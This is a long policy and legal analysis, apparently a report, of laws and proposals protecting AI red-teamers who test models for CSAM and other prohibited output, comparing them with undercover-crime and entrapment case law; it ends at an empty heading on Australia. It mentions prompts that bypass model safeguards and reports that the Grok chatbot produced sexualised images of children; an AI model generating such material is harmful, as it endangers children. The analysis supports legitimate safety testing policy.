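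The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in the House in July 2026, also had no provision for security research. It had not become law by early December, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026).

In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no statutory defence for researchers. Members of Parliament have tried to create one by amending several bills, including what became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* lists withdrawn amendments. In December 2025, however, a minister said the government was looking at creating a defence.

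In May 2026, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that the proposed defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. They would have to do the work personally and be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which only about 300 people held. Prompting a chatbot isn't scanning, so the defence wouldn't help most AI red-teamers. The plans also left open what happens when an AI agent carries out the test. The Home Office said it was still refining them.

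The UK government's AI security plans of October 2026 don't change computer misuse law for testers. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) covers using AI to find weaknesses in government systems, reporting serious incidents and near misses, and preparing for incidents involving autonomous agents. On 19 October, ministers also tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that deals with AI incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

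Reform of the Computer Misuse Act may take a while. Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency told reporters that another part of the reform, a new court order to restrict suspected hackers, was due in late 2027 or early 2028 (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*).

Even official testers need access to models as well as legal protection. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Muncaster (2026) reported that the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had since resumed testing frontier models.

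### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. AI researchers worried that this covered attempts to get past a model's safeguards, so they petitioned for an exemption. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote to the Copyright Office to support legal protection for AI research.

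The Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, refused the exemption because the office had concluded that section 1201 doesn't apply to three common practices: using prompts to bypass a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and evading limits on how quickly a user can send requests. Testers who do only these things therefore don't need an exemption.

The finding is an official reading of the statute, and a tester could cite it if a developer threatened to sue under section 1201. It does not affect the CFAA or a developer's terms of service. Geiger and Chopra add that someone who breaks encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security could still be liable. Security research has its own exemption from section 1201. That exemption gives no protection under other laws and comes up for renewal every three years. Comments on the latest renewal were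 due on 28 September 2026.

### Terms of service and the 2024 proposal

A developer's terms of service are the rules that outside testers are most likely to break. Longpre and colleagues compared seven AI companies in early 2024 and found that the terms prohibited independent tests for most kinds of sensitive flaws. A company that objected could close the researcher's account or sue. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to offer any appeal.

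The group knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. An artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. Suspensions without refunds could soon cost hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account was difficult because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

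Fear of losing access affected which tests researchers ran. Some might choose a mild test of a text model over a more revealing test of images, or share their findings only with close contacts. Much of the research used Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test without risking an account.

The group drew this evidence from its own experience and informal conversations, and withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. This shows that suspensions happened at four companies, but not how often. The group acknowledged that the evidence also leaves out researchers whom the legal risk had already scared away, so it may understate the problem.

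Longpre and colleagues asked developers to offer two safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company would agree not to sue good-faith researchers and would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA. Under the technical one, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts and would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days, and avoid disrupting systems or using other people's data.

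They thought it essential that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both kept that power for themselves in their existing policies for security researchers. Instead, universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a suspension. These measures would not protect researchers from criminal charges, so they also recommended that governments provide guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbours for testing that might produce illegal content.

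After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the group still found the scope ambiguous. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* reported that by August 2026 several developers ran voluntary programmes for vetted outside researchers. It urged the developers to publish what "vetted" means so that researchers without an institution could qualify. Longpre and colleagues had already complained that access programmes favoured researchers with connections to the companies. A safe harbour for everyone who follows the rules would avoid that problem.

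The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains a more detailed undertaking. Developers who sign its chapter on safety and security agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the models or publishing their findings. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a serious risk to public safety, use their findings as threats or ignore the developer's disclosure procedure. The code is voluntary and exempts nobody from criminal law. Developers choose the evaluators under criteria that they publish, so a researcher who tests a model without applying can't count on this protection.

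### The case for a federal safe harbour

No company can waive federal criminal law, so Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow statute that lets AI companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She argues that the law should encourage companies to make these models as safe as they can, because tens of millions of people use them. Her example of a workable bill is the REPORT Act of 2024, which made companies keep their reports of CSAM for longer and passed the Senate by unanimous consent.

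She thinks the quicker options are weaker. The Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" for red-teamers, much as it did for security researchers, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one, just as President Trump revoked President Biden's executive orders on AI within days of taking office. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, but that would not work for a whole industry.

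In an April 2026 document, OpenAI separately asked states to protect good-faith efforts to detect and report CSAM, preserve evidence, and carry out safety research and red-teaming. It also asked the federal government to clearly protect red-teaming that involves images. In the same document, it urged states to punish attempts to create CSAM, including deliberate prompts that a model refuses. These requests need to go together because a tester's prompt can look exactly like an offender's, so a state that widened its law on attempts without protecting testers would make their work riskier.

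Critics worry that a safe harbour could protect an offender who poses as a safety worker to generate CSAM. To address this, Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This would make it much harder for a stranger to invent a research project after an arrest. But it would also exclude many of the independent researchers whom Longpre and colleagues wanted to help, and it would not address the problem of an employee who carelessly leaves illegal images on an unsecured drive.

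OpenAI wants the state safe harbours to exclude conduct that is "negligent, reckless, or unlawful". The exclusion for negligence deals with the careless employee, as long as a court can tell what careful testing looks like, but OpenAI sets no standard for this. The exclusion for unlawful conduct is harder to understand because making the image is itself unlawful. On a broad reading, the safe harbour would protect nobody who needed it. A workable statute would have to name the offences from which it exempts testers.

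Pfefferkorn has also met an objection in Congress that making testing legally safer would help "Big Tech" when it ought to be punished. Pixel Envy's blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with her about the law but doubts that xAI, whose Grok chatbot made sexualised images of children, is much interested in making its model safer. That doubt is fair, since a safe harbour removes one reason not to test but doesn't oblige anyone to do it. The post also criticises AI companies for often outsourcing red-teaming to contractors in developing countries. An American statute would not protect those contractors from the criminal law where they live.

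Several bills in Congress deal with related problems, but none of the following would protect a tester who prompts a model for CSAM:

- The Safe Cloud Storage Act would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for the police. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026 and the House received it the next day, according to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*.
- A 2025 Senate bill would give limited protection to developers who remove CSAM from training data, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*.
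- H.R. 1283 would prohibit CSAM made with AI, and so would add a ban instead of an exemption. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as only "introduced" in June.

### What the permissions ask of testers

The undercover rules cover whether a crime is necessary, who approved it and what records exist. The table compares the main permissions and proposals for testers on these points, and on whether they limit how much pressure a tester may apply.

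| | Kind of permission | Necessity | Prior approval | Records or reports | Limit on pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Charging policy | Not required | None | None | Method must be designed to avoid harm |
| Copyright Office finding | Reading of a statute | Not required | None | None | None for the three listed practices |
| Proposal by Longpre and colleagues | Company promise | Not required | Possible, through a trusted body | Prompt reports of flaws | No privacy violations, disruption or destroyed data |
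| EU code of practice | Voluntary undertaking by developers | Not required | Developer selects evaluators | Developer's disclosure procedure | No deliberate disruption or serious public danger |
| Pfefferkorn's proposal | Federal statute | Not specified | Job or contract with the company | Not specified | Not specified |
| OpenAI's proposal | State laws and federal protection | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No negligent or reckless conduct |
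| UK plan for scanning | Statutory defence | None reported | Personal accreditation | None reported | Stop on finding a flaw |

British officials must consider lawful alternatives first, but nothing in the table requires testers to do so. Such a duty would matter most for CSAM, because indirect methods like Thorn's may answer some questions without anyone making an illegal image.

Most of the prior checks are on the person rather than the test, so an employee or accredited researcher could run a test that nobody had reviewed. Longpre and colleagues come closer to a check on the test itself by asking companies for an independent review of research proposals.

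The lack of record-keeping is a more serious gap. A report to the developer about a flaw doesn't show everything the model generated, who saw it or when somebody deleted it. Without a log of these details, it would be hard for honest CSAM testers to prove good faith and for prosecutors to expose dishonest ones.

The limits on how far testers may go mostly protect other people, their data and the service. None of the American or European permissions expressly restricts how hard a tester may push the model itself, which suits a capability test. The British plan for scanning is much stricter. Researchers would have to stop before confirming that a flaw was real or measuring how serious it was, although system owners usually want that proof before they fix anything.

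## The United Kingdom's defence for authorised AI testing

The UK Parliament has moved towards the protection for testers that Pfefferkorn wants from Congress. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) allow ministers to create a technology testing defence for authorised testers who make a model produce CSAM or certain other illegal sexual content.

Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but the defence doesn't exist yet. The Act only gives ministers the power to create it by regulations, and sets no deadline. As of early December, ministers appear to have made no regulations, opened no consultation and authorised nobody, so a tester who produces an illegal image has no protection under section 111.

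### Why testers needed protection

In the United Kingdom it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material, even if AI has invented the child. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, explains in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that the law prevented developers and child protection groups from testing directly whether a model would produce such images. Most companies therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

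The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed, welcomed the government's plan. It pointed out that a tester could commit an offence by inadvertently creating criminal imagery (IWF, 2025).

The Home Office described the technical consequences in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025. Developers could not identify when their safeguards failed or verify that a repair had worked. Indirect methods are particularly weak at verifying repairs. They may suggest that a model can combine two concepts, but not whether a new filter reliably stops it from doing so.

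Ministers also argued that the problem was growing. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced that reports of AI-generated CSAM had more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report refers to a web page, which may hold many images. The announcement's notes show that the number of AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, though more of them were in the most serious category. The increase is clearer for video, with IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) counting 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. None of these figures shows which models made the material, so they are little help in estimating how much of it better testing would have prevented.

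### What sections 111 and 112 allow

The power belongs to the Secretary of State, which in British statutes means any of the senior ministers who hold that title. The November announcement named the Technology Secretary and the Home Secretary. One of them would make regulations that provide the defence, then authorise particular people or organisations to rely on it. According to the UK Government's memorandum, the Secretary of State could authorise someone inside the Home Office or another department.

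The defence can cover "technology testing activities", which are activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" a test. The purpose of the test must be to investigate either whether someone has made or adapted a piece of technology to create prohibited material, or whether the technology can be used to create it. An example of the first is testing a model that offenders have been trading, and an example of the second is a developer testing an ordinary image generator before releasing it. The words "in connection with" probably cover storing an output or showing it to a colleague, though regulations could settle that.

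"Prohibited material" is narrower than a prohibited output in the general sense, because it depends entirely on a list of crimes in section 112. For England and Wales, the list names 12 provisions. They cover:

- indecent photographs and other prohibited images of children
- AI models made or adapted to generate child abuse images
- "paedophile manuals", meaning advice on how to abuse children
- extreme pornography, and pornography that shows strangulation or suffocation
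- sharing intimate photographs, and creating or requesting fake ones of adults
- obscene publications and indecent messages.

Possessing a model built to generate CSAM is now illegal, with a maximum sentence of five years, so investigators need protection before they can keep a copy to examine. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the Act's child abuse measures, gives this as a use for the testing defence. It also records that Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have separate defences. Because requesting a fake intimate image is an offence, a tester's prompt could be a crime even if the model refuses. The inclusion of manuals extends the defence to text. Lord Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, mentioned advice on grooming techniques as something that testers would now be able to look for.

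Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists, which differ from the English one. Scotland's list includes disclosing an intimate photograph but no offence of creating a fake one. Northern Ireland's list has no offence specific to intimate images.

Weapons, terrorism and computer misuse are missing from all three lists. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to hold some kinds of information useful to terrorists without a reasonable excuse, but a British team that repeated GAO's tests and obtained a workable bomb plan could not use the testing defence. The defence also would not help someone whose test involved unauthorised access to a computer.

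Ministers can change the list by regulations, and the power's wording doesn't limit them to sexual offences. But the Home Office justified the power as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images, and the heading above section 111 refers to "Obscenity etc offences". A minister who used the power to add terrorism offences would risk a legal challenge.

The rest of section 111 deals with control of the testers. Regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation or let the Secretary of State decide them. They may also allow the Secretary of State to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and to charge fees to cover the scheme's costs. They may make breaching a condition a criminal offence, punishable by a fine but not by prison. All of these powers are optional, and the Act itself doesn't require any conditions, although Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who moved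 the amendments, promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" in Parliament (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

### Why Parliament will not vote on each tester

When the bill reached the House of Lords, it already contained a narrower power that would have let ministers authorise tests to investigate CSA image generators, the models built to produce child sexual abuse images. On 12 November 2025 the government tabled the two clauses that became sections 111 and 112. These extended the power to adult material and replaced authorisation by regulations with a defence for people a minister authorises.

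According to the memorandum, regulations that create the defence or change the list of offences need the approval of both Houses of Parliament before they take effect. The Home Office thought this right because the regulations would provide a defence to serious crimes that Parliament itself had created, and might also add new offences.

Parliament does not vote on authorisations. The Home Office described choosing a tester and setting the conditions as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". It expected the conditions to be technical and the group of testers to change, and it wanted to approve new testers promptly to avoid a gap in the country's ability to test.

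That is a good reason for not asking Parliament to vote on individual companies. Its members would be badly placed to judge whether a laboratory stores its data securely, and a vote could take months. It is a weaker reason for letting ministers set the conditions, such as how many illegal images a company may make, who may look at them and how soon they must be deleted. These questions are partly technical, but they are also the main ones a sceptical member of the public would want Parliament to consider. Under section 111, Parliament could approve regulations that leave all of them for a minister to settle later.

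The Home Office asked for the power to create an offence in case the finished scheme needed one. It worried that an authorised tester might fail "substantially" to keep to safety conditions, and said that the sensitivity of the material "may require" a criminal sanction, but it was still considering other ways of managing the risk.

A committee of the Scottish Parliament questioned the arrangement because Scotland could have passed its own testing defence. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records the replies. The UK government wanted a single scheme so that every tester would face the same criteria and safeguards. It only has to consult Scottish ministers, because requiring their consent might slow the scheme down. The Scottish government agreed that one decision-maker would be quicker and more consistent.

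The committee accepted the power in principle but noted that two legislatures can achieve consistency by coordinating separate laws. It also noted that the Scottish Parliament would have no formal chance to examine regulations that change Scottish criminal law. The Scottish government offered to write to the relevant committee when ministers use the power.

### The plans for testing conditions

The government has described the aims of the conditions but hasn't published a draft. In November 2025 it promised to convene experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards that would protect sensitive data, prevent illegal content from leaking and support the researchers' wellbeing. AISI has since said it will work with the Home Office to consult industry, child safety organisations, police and academics, and that the conditions will also set "clear parameters" for the tests.

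AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities. The IWF has offered to be one of them. Like Pfefferkorn's proposal, the scheme would make it hard for offenders to pose as testers, but it would probably also exclude most independent researchers.

AISI also published a safety protocol with Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, for developers and the platforms that host models. It covers risks that formal tests miss, as well as what to do with test results. It includes principles for designing models that are harder to misuse and suggests ways for hosting platforms to monitor and restrict access. It also lists unsolved problems, including how to reliably detect CSAM in training data and model outputs. The protocol is guidance, so following it gives a tester no defence to a criminal charge.

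Even with full legal protection, tests before release cannot fully prevent misuse. AISI accepts this, particularly for open-weight models, which people can download, alter and run on their own computers. A developer might test such a model thoroughly, find nothing and release it, and someone could then train it on abuse images. This is partly why, in addition to testing models, AISI plans to study how offenders make and exchange the material.

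### Permission or obligation

Campaigners mostly welcomed the defence but complained that testing was voluntary. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, told the BBC that testing "cannot be optional" and that developers should be required to use the new provision (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, 2025). Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, made the same argument in the Lords and twice proposed a remedy.

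Her first attempt, Amendment 266, appears in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). It would have made online services, including AI models, assess how likely people were to use them to create child abuse images. A service regulated under the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom and agree on steps to reduce it. Other services would have had to agree on steps with the National Crime Agency, or face a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

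Lord Hanson asked Kidron to withdraw her amendment, arguing that it would put "unmanageable and unnecessary operational burdens" on the two agencies and cause legal uncertainty by duplicating the Online Safety Act. Kidron replied that officials had used the same objections about capacity and legal difficulty to keep the ban on image generators out of earlier bills. The government had since adopted that ban, which weakens the objections but doesn't show that they were wrong about her amendment.

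Kidron came back in March 2026 with Amendment 209, which added deadlines. Under the UK Parliament's amendment paper, regulated companies would have two working days to report a risk, and Kidron said they would have 14 days to reduce it. She told the Lords that the testing defence was "permission, not obligation—and permission is not enough", according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). One supporter added that a legal duty would help parents sue companies whose services had been used against their children.

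Another speaker agreed with the aim but doubted the method, because companies would be assessing themselves. The speaker asked what standard they would have to meet and what would happen if an assessment was superficial. These are fair questions, because a duty that left them unanswered could produce a lot of paperwork and few real tests. The minister pointed to the testing defence and to a new government amendment that would bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act. Kidron said officials had told her that the amendment would cover only chatbots, not other generative models.

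Ministers had avoided committing to making tests a legal requirement. In February, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a written question on the subject by saying that "no option is off the table". Later in March the IWF was still asking for compulsory assessment before release, this time in a separate AI bill.

The two sides were partly arguing about different duties. A company could meet a duty to assess risk through indirect methods, without making an illegal image, but a duty to test directly would require making one and so could not sensibly begin until the defence was in place. Sections 111 and 112 contain neither duty.

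### Comparison with undercover crime

Both section 29B, the British power to authorise crimes by covert sources, and the testing provisions let the state permit conduct that would otherwise be criminal, but they differ on most other points.

| | Undercover crime: section 29B | AI testing: sections 111 and 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Authoriser | Designated official in a listed public body | Secretary of State |
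| Who can receive permission | Informant or undercover officer | Anyone the Secretary of State authorises, including government staff |
| Purpose | National security, economic well-being, or dealing with crime or disorder | Finding out whether technology was made to create prohibited material, or can create it |
| Necessity | Official must believe the crime is necessary | No express test |
| Proportionality | Official must believe the crime is proportionate | No express test |
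| Lawful alternatives | Official must take them into account | No express duty |
| Crimes covered | No list; Human Rights Act applies | Listed sexual and obscenity offences only |
| Time limit | 12 months in writing, 72 hours if urgent and oral | None in the Act |
| Judicial check | Notice to a Judicial Commissioner within seven days | None |
| Vote in Parliament | None on authorisations | On regulations, but not on authorisations |
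| Instigation | No express rule | No express rule |
| Legal effect | Lawful for all purposes, with one exception | Defence to the listed offences |
| Going beyond the permission | No protection for the excess | Regulations may create an offence punishable by a fine |

Under the testing provisions, a minister can protect testers only from the offences on the list, whereas an official can authorise a covert source to commit almost any kind of crime.

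The rules for AI testing are much looser on necessity and proportionality than those for undercover agents. The permitted purposes impose some limit, because a minister cannot authorise someone to make CSAM for entertainment or profit. But once a test has a proper purpose, the Act does not require the minister to consider whether it is worth doing. A company might receive permission to generate hundreds of illegal images even if it could learn all it needed by Thorn's indirect method. Conditions could prevent this by requiring testers to try lawful methods first and stop once they have an answer.

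The gap in judicial oversight is smaller than it looks in the table, since the Judicial Commissioner cannot veto an undercover crime, although the Commissioner does see every authorisation. Someone could ask a court to review a minister's decision to authorise a tester, as with other ministerial decisions, but they would have to know about it first, and section 111 doesn't require the government to publish the names of testers. Section 111 also has no equivalent of the rule that stops police officials from authorising their own activities, so a department could approve tests by its own staff with no outside check unless the regulations add one.

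Neither scheme has a rule on instigation. The courts partly make up for this in undercover cases, but models are never tried, so the conditions will have to require any control, or even any record, of how hard testers push a model.

Conduct within a section 29B authorisation is not a crime, but a tester with a defence has still done what the offence describes and relies on the defence to avoid conviction, so police could investigate before learning that the testing was authorised. The regulations will have to settle whether the tester must prove the defence or only produce some evidence for it, and whether breaching a condition removes it. If a breach does remove the defence, a company that deletes its images a day late could be prosecuted for making them; otherwise, the most it would risk for the breach itself is a fine.

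Section 29B also blocks most civil claims, but section 111 provides only a defence to listed crimes. If a tester checks whether a model will undress a photograph of a real woman and the result leaks, the defence might protect the tester from prosecution for creating the image, but it would not stop the woman from suing. The defence also does not bind other countries. An American developer with an office in London could have a British authorisation for the test and still break US federal law if its staff in California opened the images.

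## Court decisions on instigation

Most laws that authorise undercover crime leave instigation to the courts, which deal with it only after a defendant complains. Courts generally let the police offer someone a chance to break the law, but object when the state prosecutes a crime it caused. To tell the two apart, American federal courts look mainly at what the defendant was ready to do before the police approached, while Canadian and English courts look mainly at how the police behaved.

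### Predisposition in American law

A federal court first accepted an entrapment defence in 1915. An immigration agent had urged a man named Woo Wai and others to bring Chinese immigrants into the country illegally, because he hoped to use the crime to extract information from them. According to Hodgen's *Resuscitating the Entrapment Defense*, a 2021 article on why the defence so often fails, the court thought that upholding a conviction officials had obtained in this way would be against public policy.

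The Supreme Court adopted the entrapment defence in *Sorrells v. United States* (1932). During Prohibition, an undercover agent repeatedly asked Sorrells for illegal liquor and appealed to him as a fellow war veteran. The Court reasoned that Congress could not have wanted officials to enforce its laws by luring innocent people into breaking them. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), a government informer pretended to be in drug withdrawal and begged Sherman to help him buy drugs. Sherman gave in only after several requests. The Court ruled that this was entrapment as a matter of law, which meant that no jury could properly convict him.

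*The Anomaly of Entrapment* (Roth, 2014) explains that the modern entrapment defence has two elements. The defendant must first show that a government agent induced the crime. A request alone isn't enough, and inducement normally requires something more, such as an offer above the market price, an appeal to sympathy or friendship, or requests so persistent that they amount to harassment. If the defendant shows inducement, the prosecution must prove that he was predisposed to commit the crime anyway. If it proves this, the defence fails, however much pressure the agent applied.

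*United States v. Russell* (1973), in which an agent supplied a chemical for making methamphetamine, shows how far agents may go with a willing target. Russell argued that the government had become too involved in the crime, but the Court ruled against him because he had been ready to make the drug. It added that police conduct might one day be so outrageous that due process would bar a conviction, even if the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime. Lower courts have based the separate due process defence discussed in *Kaminski* on this remark.

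### The 26 months of mailings in *Jacobson*

The US Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) settled when the predisposition must exist. In February 1984 Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old farmer in Nebraska, ordered two magazines from a Californian bookshop, and they turned out to contain photographs of nude boys. The pictures showed no sexual activity and it was legal to receive them. Jacobson testified that he had expected the models to be at least 18. Within three months, Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit pictures of children by post, and postal inspectors found his name on the bookshop's mailing list.

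Two government agencies then approached him through five invented organisations and an invented pen pal:

- In January 1985, a postal inspector wrote as the "American Hedonist Society", which defended the right to read what one liked. Jacobson joined and filled in a questionnaire. He indicated that he enjoyed sexual material about preteens, but also that he opposed paedophilia.
- In May 1986, after another postal employee had found his name in a file, he heard from a supposed consumer research company. He replied that he was interested in "teenage sexuality".
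- A supposed lobbying group, the "Heartland Institute for a New Tomorrow", sent a second survey. Jacobson wrote back about threats to the freedom of the press. The group told him that it wanted to repeal most laws on sex, and would pay for its lobbying by selling items from a catalogue.
- The postal employee wrote to him as "Carl Long", using a technique called "mirroring", which means claiming to share the other person's interests. Jacobson said that he liked men in their late teens and early twenties. He stopped writing after two letters.
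- In spring 1987, the Customs Service posed as a Canadian company and sent him a brochure for illegal photographs. He placed an order, which nobody filled.
- The Postal Service wrote as the "Far Eastern Trading Company", complained of "hysterical nonsense" about pornography and offered a way to avoid customs inspections. Jacobson asked for the catalogue and ordered an illegal magazine.

Inspectors delivered a photocopy of the magazine and arrested him. They searched his house and found the two old magazines and the government's own mail, but nothing else to suggest that he collected child pornography. A jury convicted him.

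The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The government admitted that it had induced the crime, so the only dispute was over predisposition, which the majority held prosecutors had to prove existed before agents first approached the defendant. The only evidence from that time was a legal purchase. It indicated his tastes but did not show that he would break the law to satisfy them, since most people obey even laws they dislike. The later evidence did not prove predisposition either, because the government had by then spent more than two years telling him that he had, or ought to have, a right to such material. The majority thought he probably could not have put entrapment to the jury if agents had simply offered him the magazine and he had promptly ordered it.

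Justice O'Connor dissented. She noted that agents had offered Jacobson only two chances to buy, and that he took both and said he might order more. Nobody met him, threatened him or played on his sympathy, and he could have thrown the letters away. She also saw a good reason for the questionnaires, since an unannounced offer might shock an innocent person or reach a child. She argued that courts should assess predisposition as of the moment an agent first suggests the crime. Otherwise every defendant would claim that the agents' earlier contact had made him willing. A corrupt official, for example, could say that hearing the size of the bribe had made him want to take it.

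O'Connor is right that the pressure on Jacobson was mild compared with the begging in *Sherman*, but the majority has the better argument about evidence. The prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he would have committed the crime without the government's letters, and after 26 months of them nobody could say that with confidence. The decision has had a limited effect on ordinary stings. The US Department of Justice's *Recent Entrapment Cases*, a page in its archived manual for prosecutors, calls the facts unusual and says the case can be distinguished from most others.

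### The objective test

A minority of American states apply an objective test of police conduct, under which the defence succeeds if officers used unreasonable inducements, whatever the defendant's record or character. The Model Penal Code, a draft code that many states have drawn on, uses the same test, and Hodgen reports that most scholars prefer it.

The objective test protects people with criminal records, who can rarely show that they weren't predisposed. It also gives the police a clearer standard, because they control their own methods but can't know a stranger's state of mind. Its drawback is that a court may release someone who would have committed the crime without any pressure. Some scholars go further and argue that predisposition doesn't exist, since how people respond depends on what they are offered. They would look at how defendants respond to inducements at the ordinary market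 level.

### Suspicion before contact in Canada

In *R. v. Mack* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada also focused on police conduct, but it added a limit on whom the police may approach. An informer had pressured and threatened a former drug user until, in the Court's view, an average person might have given in to get rid of the informer.

The English Court of Appeal's *R. v Ali Syed* (2018) quotes the Canadian test in full. Under that test, police entrap a person if they offer an opportunity to commit a crime without reasonably suspecting that the person is already engaged in crime, unless they are acting in a "bona fide inquiry". They also entrap a suspect, or someone they meet in such an inquiry, if they go beyond offering an opportunity and induce the offence.

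In a bona fide inquiry, the police investigate a place where they reasonably suspect a certain kind of crime. They may then offer people associated with the place the chance to commit that crime, even without suspecting those people individually. The Court accepted that this could draw in someone who would otherwise never have broken the law, but thought the risk unavoidable if the police were to deal with organised crime such as the drug trade.

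In the United States, by contrast, police may approach anyone. O'Connor wrote in her *Jacobson* dissent that the Supreme Court had never required reasonable suspicion before an investigation began, and worried that the majority's decision might lead lower courts to think it was required.

The Canadian rule is harder to apply to phones. *R. v. Ahmad* (2020) concerned two men whom police had called after receiving unverified tips that their numbers were used to sell drugs. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that a phone number could count as a place under suspicion, but held that an officer with only a bare tip had to hear something that supported it before offering to buy drugs. In Ahmad's call, the officer said he had heard that Ahmad could help him out, and Ahmad asked what he needed. The officer asked for drugs only after that reply, so the conviction stood. In Williams's call, the officer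 asked for drugs before Williams had said anything to support the tip, and the Court found entrapment.

Two years later, *R. v. Ramelson* (2022) applied the rule to a website. Police in York Region, near Toronto, had placed false advertisements in the escort section of Backpage, a classified advertising site. The advertisements gave the person's age as 18, but when men replied, the officer posing as her said she was younger. The Court warned that a website can expose many innocent people to a police offer, so judges should consider what people use it for and how they interact there. It found that the police had reasonable suspicion about a narrow enough part of the site, and ruled against Ramelson.

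### The "unexceptional opportunity" in England

English courts have long refused to treat entrapment as a defence. In 1979 one judge said that Eve, in blaming the serpent for the forbidden fruit, offered "at most a plea in mitigation". In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords kept that rule but confirmed that judges can stop a prosecution when the state has lured someone into committing a crime.

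The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, dealt with two drug cases. In Looseley's, police were investigating a pub where they suspected dealing. An officer was given Looseley's name there, phoned him and bought drugs from him three times. The Lords held that the prosecution was proper. In the other case, officers were selling cheap contraband cigarettes on a housing estate and asked a buyer to get them heroin. He told them he was "not into heroin" but eventually agreed, later explaining that it was "a favour for a favour". The trial judge stopped the case, and the Lords held that he was entitled to.

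Lord Nicholls suggested asking whether the police had only given the defendant an "unexceptional opportunity" to break the law. An opportunity is unexceptional if other people in the same circumstances might have offered it. For example, a plain-clothes officer who buys lager from a shop without the right licence behaves like any customer. The comparison is less helpful for large drug deals because, as Lord Hoffmann noted, ordinary members of the public don't take part in them, so courts have to compare the officer with an ordinary criminal instead. Ultimately, a judge must decide whether the police behaved so badly that a trial would bring the justice system into disrepute.

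Lord Hoffmann also thought predisposition irrelevant, because the court is judging the police. In practice, it is hard to judge police conduct without considering the defendant. In *R. v Moore & Anor* (2013), the Court of Appeal said that police conduct and the defendant's disposition are in many respects two sides of the same question, since an offer that tempts one person may have little effect on another.

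The defendant in that case, Mia Moore, had never sold drugs before. Undercover officers in south-east London were building a cover story by selling cheap goods that they implied were stolen. Moore had made two purchases, for £30 and £32, when an officer called "Jason" asked whether anyone nearby had cocaine. She immediately said she could get it "in big bits", and went on to help supply eight ounces. Her lawyer argued that the officers had groomed her with the cheap goods, but the court thought a few tens of pounds' worth of goods could hardly explain her supplying that much cocaine. The court assumed that she might not have committed these crimes without the opportunity the officers gave her, but still upheld her conviction. In England, a conviction can therefore stand even if the crime would not have happened without the police.

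In Syed's case, the Court of Appeal applied the same approach to terrorism online. In 2016, Security Service officers posing as "Abu Yusuf" exchanged messages with Haroon Syed over five months. Syed contacted them first, asked them for weapons, chased them when they were slow and applied for a bank loan to pay for a bomb. The court agreed with the trial judge that Syed had been "in the driving seat". It also held that police may treat a chatline or website as a suspicious place, as they would a pub.

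### Police illegality in Australia

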